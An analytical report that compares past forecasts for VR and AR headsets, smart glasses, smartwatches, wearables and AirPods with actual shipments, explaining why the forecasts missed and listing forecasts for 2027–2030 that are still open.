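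In March 2017, IDC's *Augmented and VR headset market to reaching 99.4 million units in 2021* (2017) predicted a tenfold rise from 10.1 million headsets in 2016. A few months later, IDC forecast 67.1 million VR headsets and 24.6 million AR headsets for 2021. The AR forecast implied about 150-fold growth in five years, and IDC expected businesses to buy more than 80% of the AR headsets.

Actual shipments of AR and VR headsets in 2021 totaled 11.2 million, according to IDC's *AR/VR Headset Shipments Grew Dramatically in 2021*. Meta's Quest 2, a VR headset, made up 78% of them, so at most 2.5 million were AR headsets and the AR forecast was at least ten times too high.

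IDC's *Virtual Reality Headsets Expected to Drive Near-Term Growth* lowered the forecast for 2021 to 81.2 million headsets, and its *Virtual Reality Moves from the Pocket to the PC and Console* (2017) lowered it again to 59.2 million. The two cuts totaled 40% in nine months, but the forecast was still more than five times too high. This was partly because most of the headsets counted in 2016 were cheap holders for a smartphone, such as Samsung's Gear VR, which phone makers often bundled with a handset. When the makers stopped bundling them, the base from which IDC had projected growth disappeared.

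| Forecast | Target year | Predicted | Counted | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digi-Capital, 2015 (Merel) | 2020 | $150 billion | $12 billion | 12.5 |
| Digi-Capital, 2016 (Advanced Television) | 2020 | $120 billion | $12 billion | 10 |
| IDC, August 2016 | 2020 | $162 billion | $12 billion | 13.5 |
| Goldman Sachs, fast case | 2025 | $182 billion | $11.5 billion (2024) | About 16 |
| Goldman Sachs, base case | 2025 | $80 billion | $11.5 billion (2024) | About 7 |
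| Goldman Sachs, slow case | 2025 | $23 billion | $11.5 billion (2024) | About 2 |
| Goldman Sachs, base case | 2025 | 125 million units | 3.9 million | 32 |
| IDC, March 2017 | 2021 | 99.4 million units | 11.2 million | 8.9 |
| IDC, December 2017 | 2021 | 59.2 million units | 11.2 million | 5.3 |
| IDC, 2018 | 2022 | 68.9 million units | 8.8 million | 7.8 |

Forecasts for the year ahead were much more accurate. In March, IDC's *Slower Growth for AR/VR Headset Shipments in 2023* (2023) predicted that 10.1 million headsets would ship that year, about 1.5 times the actual number of about 6.7 million.

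Deloitte (2016) predicted that about 2.5 million VR headsets, worth $700 million, would be sold in 2016, mostly to keen gamers. IDC later counted 9.2 million, worth $2.1 billion. Much of the gap probably comes from headsets that hold a phone, which Deloitte seems to have left out. Deloitte's description of the buyers has held up better than most of that year's numbers, since Ubrani and Llamas found in 2026 that demand for headsets was increasingly concentrated among gamers.

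### Apple Vision Pro

Apple started selling the Vision Pro in February 2024 for $3,499. It is a mixed-reality headset, which blocks the wearer's view but shows the room through outward-facing cameras. A year earlier, Ball had expected that a price of $2,000 to $3,000 would limit the headset mainly to people who design 3D objects for a living.

Apple does not publish unit sales for the Vision Pro, so forecasts of its first-year sales are hard to check. IDC's forecast for the whole headset market is easier to check. In March 2024, IDC (2024) predicted that shipments would grow 44.2% that year to 9.7 million, helped by the Vision Pro and other launches. By September, IDC's *Mixed and Extended Reality Headsets to Drive Strong Growth Through 2028* (2024) forecast a fall of 1.5%, to about 6.6 million.

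Around 7.5 million headsets and display glasses shipped in 2024. This estimate takes the 10.2 million headsets and glasses implied by Llamas and Ubrani's growth rate and subtracts the 2.7 million display-less glasses reported in *Smart Glasses Surge* (Ubrani, 2026). IDC's first forecast was therefore about 30% too high, and its revised forecast was about 12% too low. In September IDC had also expected this market to grow 41.4% in 2025, but shipments of mixed- and virtual-reality headsets, which made up most of it, fell 42.8%.

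Apple remained a minor seller. It was missing from IDC's list of leading vendors in early 2025, which IDC (2025) attributed to shops already having enough stock. In the second quarter of 2026 it had 2.6% of mixed-reality shipments, or roughly 13,000 headsets.

### Why the market kept receding

Ball's explanation is mainly about engineering. A console sits on a shelf, draws power from the wall and uses a television as its screen, while a headset has to carry its own screen, battery, cameras and processor. Because the screen is so close to the eye, it needs several times as many pixels as a television, and it has to redraw them at least 120 times a second to avoid nausea. More pixels need more computing, which drains the battery and produces heat next to the face, and a larger battery adds weight. Meta's Quest Pro, released in 2022, had a sharper screen than the Quest 2 and three times as many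 cameras, but its battery lasted two hours instead of three, it weighed 40% more, and it cost more than three times as much, at $1,500.

AR is harder still because the display has to stay readable in daylight, and Ball thinks the whole device must weigh less than about 150 grams for people to wear it all day. Tim Sweeney, the founder of the games company Epic, predicted in 2016 that PC-quality VR would fit into something like Oakley sunglasses within five to seven years. The seven years ended in 2023, when Ball thought such a device was still at least seven years away.

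HoloLens is the best evidence for the engineering explanation. In 2021 Microsoft signed a contract with the US Army worth up to $22 billion for 120,000 headsets, with software and support. Soldiers did not have to pay for the headsets or care how they looked, but in field tests in 2022 the headsets caused headaches, eyestrain and nausea serious enough to affect missions. In January 2023 Congress refused the Army's request for $400 million to buy more. Magic Leap, a start-up that raised $3.5 billion to build AR headsets, fell in value from $7 billion in 2019 to $2.5 billion in 2021.

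The rival explanation is that most people do not want a headset, however good it is. Ball partly accepts this for VR, which he says "loses the leisure war" against television, ordinary video games and everything else people do for fun. The Quest 2 is a fairly good test of this because it was affordable. It sold more than 20 million units, about as many as the PlayStation 5 or the Xbox Series X over a similar period. But Ball estimates that only a few million people a month used any VR headset in 2023, although nearly 45 million had shipped since 2016. That is under a tenth of the number shipped, compared with roughly two thirds for Apple's devices. He also reports that up to 90% of regular users of VRChat and Rec Room, two social games designed for VR, play on ordinary screens.

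People also abandon devices that are uncomfortable or unreliable, so low use alone does not show what is holding adoption back. John Carmack, then a consultant to Meta on VR, complained in 2022 that users often gave up on sessions in frustration. But the sales trend suggests that engineering is not the main obstacle, because shipments fell as headsets improved. They dropped from 11.2 million in 2021 to 8.8 million in 2022 and 6.7 million in 2023, and headset shipments fell to about 3.9 million in 2025. Shipments to businesses and other organisations held up better, growing 14.9% in 2024 with help from sales to schools, according to IDC's *Growth Expected to Pause for AR/VR Headsets* (2025).

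For VR, limited demand seems a better explanation than engineering limits, at least outside gaming and training. For AR, nobody has yet sold a light, bright and cheap device of the kind Merel imagined, so past sales are weak evidence of whether people would want one. A weakness of the engineering explanation is that its supporters can always blame the next failure on whichever specification is still missing.

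### The market in 2026

IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) covers the second quarter of 2026 and sorts devices with displays into four categories. It uses "extended reality" to mean only one type of display glasses, not headsets and glasses together.

| IDC category | What it covers | Share of shipments | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reality | Blocks the view but shows the room through cameras, such as Quest 3 and Vision Pro | 49.3% | −22.3% |
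| Extended reality | See-through glasses that mainly mirror content, for example from a phone | 46.0% | +79.8% |
| Virtual reality | Blocks the view and shows only a virtual scene | 2.8% | −37.6% |
| Augmented reality | See-through devices that add digital objects to the scene | 1.9% | +14.1% |

The overall market for devices with displays grew 5.1% in the second quarter, to about a million units. That total is an estimate based on vendor shares. In the first quarter XREAL, which makes display glasses, had 5.5% of shipments of devices with displays, but 2.0% when IDC also counted the 2.25 million glasses without displays. Those shares imply that about 1.3 million devices with displays shipped in the first quarter, and shipments fell by a fifth in the second.

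The fall in headset shipments was partly due to price and the economy. Meta raised Quest prices in April because memory chips had become more expensive, and IDC also blamed American inflation. Total shipments of devices with displays fell by about a quarter in the United States and Western Europe but grew by more than 85% in China and Japan.

AR headsets, as IDC strictly defines them, came to roughly 20,000 units in the quarter, five years after the date by which the firm had expected 24.6 million a year. With extended-reality glasses, which IDC would probably have called AR in 2017, the total is about two million a year, or a twelfth of the forecast. Most people use these glasses as a portable screen for films and games, not as the phone replacement Merel described.

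IDC expects glasses with displays to outsell headsets by 2027. In the second quarter of 2026, glasses already made up 47.9% of shipments and headsets 52.1%, so glasses could take the lead sooner. But the holiday season may favour headsets. In 2021, when the Quest 2 dominated the market, almost half the year's shipments came in the last three months.

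## Camera glasses since 2021

Analysts had expected Google Glass to open a consumer market. That market began to grow about ten years later, with glasses that had a camera but usually no screen. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, had already put a camera into sunglasses called Spectacles. In 2021 Facebook, now Meta, launched Ray-Ban Stories with EssilorLuxottica, the world's largest eyewear company and the owner of Ray-Ban and Oakley. Early that year Akins had described the coming product as "AR-capable", but it had no display, only a camera, microphones and speakers in an ordinary-looking frame.

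The second generation, Ray-Ban Meta, went on sale in October 2023, and Meta then built its AI assistant into the glasses so wearers could ask aloud about whatever the camera was pointing at. Oakley versions followed in 2025, along with a model that has a small display and comes with a wristband that reads muscle signals. In 2026 the partners added Ray-Ban Meta Optical, an adjustable frame meant for all-day wear with prescription lenses, and, in late June, a cheaper range under Meta's own name. Anzolin and Lo Nostro's *Ray-Ban maker EssilorLuxottica beats estimates as tariff refunds boost profit* gives the range's starting price as $299, a fifth of what Glass cost.

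The design avoids several of the problems that made Glass fail. Buyers get sunglasses or prescription glasses they might have bought anyway, and can use them as headphones and a camera without speaking to the assistant. EssilorLuxottica also sells them through its own chain of nearly 20,000 shops, where staff can fit the lenses. In the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Conference Call*, finance chief Stefano Grassi said a growing share of buyers were adding prescription lenses. The glasses still depend on a phone for many functions, and Computer Weekly's *XR market rewriting its own rules as smart glasses use surges* (2026) notes that the coming Google, Samsung and Snap models will need one too.

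Displays remain rare. Tang (2026) reports in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*, a Counterpoint release, that 96% of the AI glasses shipped in the first half of 2026 had no display. Horne (2026) reports in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* that the Chinese firm Rokid had 41% of the shipments with displays and Meta had 37%. Meta therefore probably shipped 100,000 or fewer units of its display model in that half-year.

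### How many people have bought them

EssilorLuxottica has published only two unit figures. Its *Q4/FY 2024 Results* (2025) put sales of Ray-Ban Meta at 2 million since launch, and its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) reported more than 7 million AI glasses sold in 2025 alone, across all its brands. For other periods, the only estimates come from market trackers.

| Period | Display-less or AI glasses | Who counted |
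|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 0.65 million | Counterpoint (implied by its growth rate for 2024) |
| 2024 | 0.68 million | ABI Research |
| 2024 | Just over 2 million | Counterpoint |
| 2024 | 2.7 million | IDC |
| 2025 | Over 7 million | EssilorLuxottica (its own sales only) |
| First half of 2026 | 4.2 million | Omdia |
| First half of 2026 | 4.7 million | IDC |

The 2024 estimates differ by a factor of four, and even the two partners, Meta and EssilorLuxottica, gave different impressions. Hollister, a journalist at The Verge, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had spoken of 1 million pairs sold in 2024. Two weeks later, EssilorLuxottica announced 2 million since October 2023. Both figures can be true only if about a million pairs sold in the last weeks of 2023, which is more than Counterpoint's figure for the whole market that year. Zuckerberg may have counted sales to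 customers while EssilorLuxottica counted deliveries to shops, or one of them may have rounded generously.

Growth continued in 2026 but slowed. Ubrani counted about 2.25 million display-less glasses in the first quarter, up 167% from a year earlier. EssilorLuxottica's revenue from AI glasses almost doubled year on year in the second quarter, but an analyst on its earnings call calculated that it was slightly below the first quarter's. In the third quarter, growth fell to 20% across all the company's wearables, according to EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026). These include Nuance Audio glasses, which amplify sound for people with hearing loss. EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026) gives the wearables revenue as €486 million, against €402 million a year earlier.

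Part of the slowdown comes from the comparison with the second half of 2025, when sales rose sharply. The cheaper Meta-branded glasses, which other manufacturers assemble, may also have taken some revenue from EssilorLuxottica.

The company's production plans were more ambitious than most analysts' forecasts. In February 2025 its chief executive, Francesco Milleri, said capacity for Ray-Ban Meta would reach 10 million units a year by the end of 2026, according to KELO, which added that the lines could also make other smart glasses and Nuance Audio. Bloomberg's *Meta Seeks Doubling of Ray-Ban AI-Glasses Output on Demand* (2026) reported that Meta had suggested raising the target to 20 million or more, and that the partners had discussed going above 30 million. The market research firm Omdia counted 3.4 million Meta glasses in the first half of 2026. Even if Meta ships twice as many in the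 second half, the year's total will be about 10 million, so the first target looks well judged, but the higher ones look premature.

Adding EssilorLuxottica's two figures to Omdia's count gives about 12 million pairs sold between October 2023 and June 2026. That would be roughly one person in 650 worldwide if each pair had gone to a different person who still wore it. The number of active wearers must be lower, but neither company has published it. Milleri told analysts that activation rates and time of use had risen constantly since launch, but gave no numbers.

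### Forecasts that were too high, and too low

In September 2020, a year before Ray-Ban Stories came out, the research group Kagan projected that global shipments of smart glasses would top 1.6 million in 2021 and 5.2 million by 2024. The 2021 forecast is hard to check because it included business glasses with displays. It seems to have been too high, since Counterpoint's figures imply shipments of only 650,000 in 2023, though they leave out glasses with see-through displays. The 2024 forecast was 1.9 times IDC's count of glasses without displays and up to 2.6 times Counterpoint's. Both ratios would be slightly lower if the counts included glasses with displays.

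Kagan's projection came true at most a year late, since EssilorLuxottica alone passed 5.2 million in 2025. Mike Paxton, who wrote the report, also correctly told Akins that a device from Facebook or Apple could be a game changer. At the time, many analysts expected Apple to unveil smart glasses in June 2021, and Gene Munster of Loup Ventures expected a mainstream pair in 2025. Apple released no smart glasses in either year.

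By early 2025 forecasters were underestimating shipments. ABI Research's *No-Display AI Smart Glasses Redefine the Future of Wearables* (2025) forecast that display-less glasses would grow from 679,004 units in 2024 to 15 million in 2030, or almost 68% a year. At that rate shipments would have been about 1.1 million in 2025 and would not have reached 7 million until 2029. Part of the error was in ABI's starting figure, which was already much lower than other firms' counts. ABI's 2018 forecast for smart glasses, by contrast, was probably at least ten times too high.

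Counterpoint Research (2025) measured 210% growth in 2024 and predicted 60% growth for 2025, which would have meant a little over 3.2 million units. It expected new competitors to turn the year into a "battle of hundreds of smart glasses". New competitors did enter the market, but Meta accounted for most of the growth.

Zuckerberg was also too cautious, though he had better information than any analyst and a reason to sound confident. He said sales might reach 2 million, or even 5 million, by the end of 2025, and they exceeded the higher figure.

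| Forecast | Made | Target year | Predicted | Counted | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kagan | September 2020 | 2024 | Over 5.2 million | 2.0–2.7 million | 1.9–2.6 |
| ABI Research, at a steady growth rate | January 2025 | 2025 | 1.1 million | Over 7 million | Under 0.2 |
| Zuckerberg, lower figure | Early 2025 | 2025 | 2 million | Over 7 million | Under 0.3 |
| Zuckerberg, higher figure | Early 2025 | 2025 | 5 million | Over 7 million | About 0.7 |
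| Counterpoint | February 2025 | 2025 | 3.2 million | Over 7 million | Under 0.5 |
| IDC, including headsets | September 2025 | 2025 | 14.3 million | 14.8 million | 0.96 |

The 2025 ratios that use EssilorLuxottica's count are upper limits, because other companies sold glasses too. IDC's *From Gaming to Gaining* (2025) was the most accurate forecast by a wide margin, but it appeared on 17 September, with only about three and a half months of the year left. It predicted growth of 39.2% for headsets and glasses together, and Ubrani and Llamas later measured 44.4%.

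The early 2025 forecasts were too low because analysts expected the 2024 surge to fade and gave little weight to the manufacturer's plans. Their caution was reasonable after a decade of forecasts that were too high. But two weeks before Counterpoint published its forecast, EssilorLuxottica had announced a capacity target of 10 million units, while Counterpoint's growth rate of 60% a year implied a total market of only about 5 million in 2026. Ignoring the target was defensible, since companies often boast about capacity, but this time it was the better guide. When one company sells most of the units, the accuracy of a forecast depends largely on predicting how well that company's next few products will sell.

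### Why the trackers disagree

Two sets of figures published within days of each other in September 2026 seem to describe different markets. TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026), which summarises IDC's tracker, reported shipments of 3.547 million units for the second quarter and the first fall in China. Counterpoint's release reported growth of 263% for the first half.

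The two numbers cover different periods and devices. IDC's 3.547 million includes 2.494 million glasses with only audio or a camera, 505,000 glasses with displays, and 548,000 virtual- and mixed-reality headsets, a category that fell 23.3%. Counterpoint counted only AI glasses. IDC's published growth rates can be used to calculate last year's figures and narrow the gap.

| Tracker | Period | What it covers | Growth in a year |
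|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Second quarter of 2026 | Headsets and all smart glasses | 35% |
| IDC | Second quarter of 2026 | Display-less glasses | About 54% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | Headsets and all smart glasses | About 70% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | Display-less glasses | About 93% |
| Omdia | First half of 2026 | AI glasses | 127% |
| Counterpoint | First half of 2026 | AI glasses | 263% |

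Removing the headsets and including the strong first quarter raises IDC's figure from 35% to about 93%. Another part of the gap comes from audio glasses without an AI assistant, which IDC includes in its display-less category. When a new type of glasses is replacing an old one, shipments of the new type grow faster than the total. In Counterpoint Research's *Global Smart Glasses Model Shipments Tracker H1 2025 Update* (2025), shipments of all smart glasses grew 110% in the first half of 2025 while the share that were AI models rose from 46% to 78%, so shipments of AI glasses grew about 256%.

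The shift to AI models cannot explain all of the 263% growth in AI shipments that Counterpoint reported for 2026. AI models already made up 78% of its market a year earlier, so if their shipments multiplied by 3.63, the whole category must have multiplied by at least 2.8, far more than IDC measured. The rest of the gap between Counterpoint and IDC must come from how they count units, most likely Meta's, since Horne reports that Counterpoint had Meta's shipments up 260%.

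EssilorLuxottica's accounts are more consistent with the lower growth figures. Its revenue from AI glasses almost doubled in the second quarter while, according to Grassi, the average price was rising, so the number of pairs it sold probably grew no faster than revenue. IDC's data for the world outside China closely match this, with shipments of display-less glasses rising from about 1.1 million to 2.2 million in the quarter. The check is not conclusive, because EssilorLuxottica's revenue may exclude some of the glasses that Meta sells itself, but growth of 100% to 130% for the half-year seems more likely than 263%.

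The fall in China is also less dramatic than it sounds. Shipments there fell 8% overall, to 611,000, with display-less glasses down 35.4% and devices with displays up 85.8%. Xiaomi launched its AI Glasses in the second quarter of 2025, almost entirely in China, and its share of IDC's worldwide market fell from 7.7% that quarter to 3.1% in the first quarter of 2026. If the glasses sold well at launch and then faded, that would explain much of the fall in China.

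IDC's 35% is therefore good evidence that growth in face-worn devices as a whole slowed in the spring of 2026, but poor evidence about camera glasses. Counterpoint's 263% supports the claim that AI glasses grew very fast over a year, but it does not show that growth was speeding up. Counterpoint's shipments of display-less glasses were only 22% higher than in the second half of 2025. *Global intelligent eyewear market surges as AR and smart glasses gain ground* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Counterpoint's wider category, "intelligent eyewear", grew 83% in the first quarter.

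The trackers also still differ on Meta's market share. For the first half of 2026, Omdia put it at 81.3% of AI glasses, and Counterpoint put it at 94% of AI glasses without displays.

### Objections from people who are not wearing them

Camera glasses became popular, but the argument over privacy that Glass had started was not settled. Kurt Opsahl of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Akins in 2021 that people in a crowd used to have some privacy because strangers would not recognise them and would soon forget them. He said that always-on cameras remove that protection, and that face-recognition software would also let wearers identify passers-by.

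Meta's main safeguard is a light that comes on during recording. Horne reports a loophole that let users cover the light once recording had started. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in a preliminary statement adopted on 13 October 2026 that because the glasses look ordinary, people nearby may not realise the device is processing their data. According to EconoTimes, the board's recommendations include noticeable lights or sounds, limits on continuous recording and livestreaming, blurring of bystanders and restrictions in sensitive places.

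Some governments want to go further. On 5 October Norway's government said it would propose a temporary ban on the glasses at selected places, including parks, beaches, schools, museums and health facilities, while an expert group considers permanent rules. It gave no date for the bill. Australia's government has proposed restricting the glasses in federal workplaces. A spokesperson for EssilorLuxottica replied that rules should protect people's rights, allow innovation and apply consistently across technologies. In 2013 the bans came from individual bars and casinos, which could only keep Glass off their own premises.

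Objections to camera glasses have not stopped sales so far. *As Android XR nears, smart glasses are only getting more popular* (Schoon, 2026) describes a near-constant backlash against Meta's glasses in the months when shipments were multiplying. The buyers are mostly not the people who object, and someone who dislikes being filmed reduces sales only if they would otherwise have bought a pair.

Sales to mid-2026 also don't show what effect restrictions would have, since the Norwegian and European announcements came in October, after the third-quarter slowdown. EssilorLuxottica's shares had already fallen by nearly half from their record a year earlier. KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* cites analysts who attributed the slump to concerns about governance and about smart glasses, particularly privacy and sales expectations. The shares rose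 more than 14% after the third-quarter results because of strong sales of ordinary eyewear.

The backlash may change the design of the glasses before it reduces demand. Counterpoint expects makers to design around the camera, and Horne mentions a report that Meta is considering glasses with microphones and AI but no camera. Such glasses would end the complaint about filming, but an assistant that can listen all day raises questions about the privacy of people the wearer talks to. Virtual Reality News suggests that discomfort about privacy could lead owners to wear their glasses less often even as shipments keep rising, which could be tested only with figures for active use.

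### Forecasts still open

Several forecasts for 2027 to 2030 can be checked over the next few years. Many give a compound annual growth rate (CAGR), the constant yearly rate that would turn the first figure into the last. IDC's forecasts from different months cover different sets of devices.

| Forecaster and date | What it covers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ABI Research, 8 January 2025 | Display-less glasses | "15 Million Shipments in 2030" |
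| Counterpoint, 26 February 2025 | Smart glasses without see-through displays | "a sustained CAGR of over 60% through 2029" |
| IDC, 17 September 2025 | Headsets and all smart glasses | "hardware volumes reaching 43.1 million in 2029" |
| IDC, 23 March 2026 | Headsets and all smart glasses | Growth of 33.5% in 2026, then "2026–2030 CAGR: 26.5%" |
| IDC, 15 June 2026 | Display-less glasses | 13.6 million in 2026 and 27.3 million in 2030 |
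| Omdia, June 2026 | Headsets and glasses with displays | 6.5 million in 2027, "an increase of 4.8%" |
| Omdia, June 2026 | Display glasses that plug into another device | "3.8 million units by 2030" |
| IDC, with its figures for the second quarter of 2026 | Headsets and glasses with displays | Growth of 78.6% in 2027, and a "38.4% CAGR from 2026 through 2030" |

Counterpoint's definition comes from SGI Europe, and the unit figures for IDC's June forecast come from Virtual Reality News. In the same forecast, IDC expects the average price of display-less glasses to fall from $376 to about $229 by 2030. Shipments would double in four years, but revenue would rise only by about a fifth, from $5.1 billion to $6.3 billion.

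IDC's forecast for 2026 already looks hard to meet. By IDC's count, manufacturers shipped about 4.7 million display-less glasses in the first half, so they would need to ship 8.9 million in the second. Shipments were also much higher in the second half of 2025 than in the first. But EssilorLuxottica's 20% growth in the third quarter is well below the pace needed, so meeting the forecast depends heavily on holiday sales and on Google's glasses, which are due by the end of the year.

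IDC's longer-term forecasts have been fairly steady. Its growth rates from March 2026 imply about 40 million headsets and glasses in 2029, close to the 43.1 million it forecast six months earlier. By contrast, its 2017 forecasts for headsets fell 40% in nine months. ABI's forecast of 15 million for 2030 now looks low, since IDC expects nearly that many in 2026. IDC's forecast for mixed-reality headsets is more doubtful. It expects shipments to fall 27.2% in 2026 and then grow 34.7% a year until 2030, but its earlier five-year forecasts of a headset boom were several times too high.

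IDC and Omdia disagree most sharply about 2027. IDC expects new display glasses, such as XREAL's Aura, to increase shipments of headsets and display glasses by more than 75% that year. Omdia (2026) expects a rise of about 5% in a similar category. The firms define the category differently, so the fair test is to compare each forecast with the same firm's count for 2027.

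## Smartwatches, fitness bands and earbuds

Most older forecasts for glasses and headsets were too high, many by a factor of ten or more. But people bought watches, fitness bands and wireless earbuds in very large numbers, which suggests that analysts don't simply overestimate every worn device. In IDC's *Worldwide Wearable Device Market, Q2 2026*, these three categories made up 97% of the 148 million wearables shipped that quarter, while glasses made up 1.7%.

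### Watches and bands

In 2013 the wrist market consisted mainly of step counters from companies such as Fitbit, plus a few early smartwatches. The market research firm Canalys divided it into smart bands, which can run other companies' apps and include smartwatches, and basic bands, which can't run those apps. In February 2014 it forecast shipments of 8 million smart bands for that year, over 23 million for 2015 and over 45 million for 2017. CENS's *Global Shipment of Wearable Bands Devices to Exceed 17 M. Units* reports that Canalys forecast over 17 million bands of both kinds for 2014.

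Two other firms forecast smartwatch sales for 2018. According to FutureFive New Zealand, Juniper Research expected 36 million and thought watches would appeal only to a niche compared with phones and tablets. BI Intelligence, in Business Insider's *SMART WATCH FORECAST*, expected 91.6 million.

| Forecast | What it covers | Predicted | Counted | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canalys, February 2014 | Smart bands, 2014 | 8 million | 4.6 million | 1.7 |
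| Canalys, February 2014 | Smart bands, 2015 | 23 million | About 18 million | 1.3 |
| Canalys, February 2014 | Smart bands, 2017 | 45 million | About 33 million | 1.4 |
| Canalys, September 2014 | Smart bands, 2015 | 28.2 million | About 18 million | 1.6 |
| Canalys, September 2014 | Basic bands, 2015 | 15.0 million | Over 37 million | Under 0.4 |
| Juniper, August 2013 | Smartwatches, 2018 | 36 million | 45–51 million | 0.7–0.8 |
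| BI Intelligence, 2014 | Smartwatches, 2018 | 91.6 million | 45–51 million | 1.8–2.0 |

None of these counts includes earbuds. Canalys' counts for 2014 and 2015 come from its *Over 720,000 Android Wear devices shipped in 2014* (2015) and *Apple shipped two-thirds of all smart watches in 2015*. The 2017 figure comes from IDC, whose shares and growth rates imply about 33 million smartwatches in 2017 and 51 million in 2018. The lower figure for 2018 comes from Strategy Analytics' *Apple Watch Captures Half of 18 Million Global Smartwatch Shipments*.

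These errors are small next to those for glasses. In 2013 Juniper forecast both smartwatches and smart glasses for 2018. Its watch forecast was somewhat too low, while its glasses forecast was 16 times too high. BI Intelligence overestimated watches by a factor of two and Google Glass by a factor of at least 34. Both firms presumably used similar methods for the two products but forecast watches far more accurately, so general optimism cannot explain the errors about glasses.

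BI Intelligence was also closer on revenue than on units, because people bought fewer watches than it expected but paid more than twice as much for each. It forecast a market of $9.2 billion, assuming an average price of about $100. Gartner (2018) put the average smartwatch price that year at $222, so 45 to 51 million watches would have brought in $10 billion to $11.4 billion.

Analysts' largest error about wrist devices was underestimating demand for the simple ones. Canalys' *Wearable band shipments set to exceed 43.2 million units in 2015* (2014) predicted that smart bands would outsell basic ones by almost two to one. The reverse happened, partly because the Chinese firm Xiaomi shipped 12 million of its cheap Mi Bands. Canalys was right, though, that cheaper smartwatches would eventually threaten basic bands. By the second quarter of 2026, smartwatches outsold bands by more than three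 to one.

The forecast of 17 million in total for 2014 is hard to score because IDC's figures for actual shipments that year differ. mHealthSpot reports that IDC first counted 19.6 million wearables of every kind, which would make the forecast about right. According to Fortune (2016), IDC later found that shipments had grown 171.6% in 2015, to 78.1 million, which implies 28.8 million in 2014 and makes the forecast look low.

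### The Apple Watch's first year

Apple unveiled its Watch in September 2014 and began selling it the following April. Elmer-DeWitt (2015) surveyed analysts twice before the launch for *How many Watches will Apple sell in 2015?* Their average forecast for 2015 sales was 22.6 million in the September survey and 22.5 million in the March survey. The March forecasts ranged from 8 million to 41 million, according to Fox Business' *How Many Apple Watch Units Will Apple Sell?*

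Analysts still disagreed after early sales data came in. Wareable's *Apple Watch sales* reports that the brokerage KGI cut its first-year estimate to 15 million in the same week that Morgan Stanley raised its own to 36 million.

*IDC Says Apple Shipped 11.6M Watches Last Year* (Rosenbaum, 2016) gives IDC's count for 2015, and Canalys counted just over 12 million. Stock analysts had forecast an average of about 22.5 million, roughly 1.9 times as many. Apple shipped 18 million watches in 2017, according to Canalys' *18 million Apple Watches ship in 2017, up 54% on 2016* (2018). It probably passed 22.5 million in 2018, about three years later than forecast, since IDC estimated that it had nearly half of the smartwatch market that year.

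Apple did not publish unit sales of its watch, so analysts disagreed even about past sales. *How Many Watches Did Apple Sell Last Quarter?* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2016) collected 26 estimates for the quarter that had just ended, ranging from 3.1 million to 10.5 million. The estimates averaged 5.8 million, while IDC counted 4.1 million and Strategy Analytics 5.1 million.

### All wearables, with and without earbuds

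Forecasts for wearables as a whole depend much more on what the count includes. In early 2019, IDC widened its category to include wireless headphones that can call up a voice assistant, such as Apple's AirPods. This raised its total for 2017 from 115.4 million, the figure in Display Daily, to 135.0 million. IDC's release the next year, *Shipments of Wearable Devices Reach 118.9 Million Units in the Fourth Quarter*, lists earbuds and headphones separately, so the older forecasts can be scored with or without them.

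| Forecast | Target year | Predicted | Counted without earbuds | Ratio | Counted with earbuds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABI Research, 2013 | 2018 | 485 million | 129 million | 3.7 | 178 million | 2.7 |
| IDC, 2014 | 2018 | 111.9 million | 129 million | 0.9 | 178 million | 0.6 |
| IDC, 2015 | 2019 | 126.1 million | 166 million | 0.8 | 336.5 million | 0.4 |
| Gartner, 2018 | 2019 | 225 million (179 million without earbuds) | 166 million | 1.1 | 336.5 million | 0.7 |

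It is fairer to score the first three forecasts without earbuds. ABI Research's *Wearable Computing Devices, Like Apple's iWatch, Will Exceed 485 Million Annual Shipments* (2013) lists watches, smart clothing and wearable cameras among the products it covered, but not headphones. IDC's 2014 forecast, reported in *Wearable tech gaining momentum* (2014), was based on three categories, with fitness trackers, smartwatches and Google Glass as examples. IDC correctly predicted that smartwatches would overtake trackers by 2018, but it also expected millions of Glass-like devices from 2016, which did not happen.

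ABI's forecast is the clear failure in the table. IDC's total passed 485 million in 2021, three years late, and only because it included earbuds. Without them, the market is still less than half that size in 2026. In 2014, ABI also forecast 90 million wearables for that year, at least three times IDC's count.

Leaving earbuds out is fair to the analysts, but it hides their failure to predict the rise of earbuds. In 2015 IDC expected wrist-worn devices to make up more than 80% of shipments throughout its five-year forecast. In 2019 they made up 48%, because earbuds, which analysts had not listed as wearable computers, had overtaken wrist-worn devices.

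### AirPods

On 7 September 2016, Apple (2016) announced the AirPods, two earbuds with no wire between them that paired with a phone when the owner opened the case. They cost $159, and reviewers disliked how they looked. According to a round-up by 9to5Mac (2016), Wired's reviewer compared wearing them to having a toothbrush in the ear, and CNET's called them ridiculous. IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame* quotes another early reviewer who called them "Expensive and easy-to-lose cigarette butts". Engadget's *The AirPods aren't a must-buy (yet)* (2016) found them as confusing as they were cool.

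Nearly all the same reviewers admired the AirPods' pairing, and several were surprised that the earbuds stayed in. Their main practical complaint was that wearers had to ask Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to change the volume, which Business Insider's reviewer thought would put off many buyers. They liked AirPods as headphones but were less sure about the assistant, which qualifies AirPods as wearable computers under IDC's definition and makes them relevant to AI mediation.

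Reviewers did not forecast AirPods sales, but analysts soon did. In the first forecast, from January 2017, the research firm Trefis predicted that Apple would ship 22 million pairs that year, assuming that one in ten iPhone buyers would want them (quoted in MacDailyNews, 2017). The most widely cited estimate of actual shipments, from the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, is 14 to 16 million, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about 1.5.

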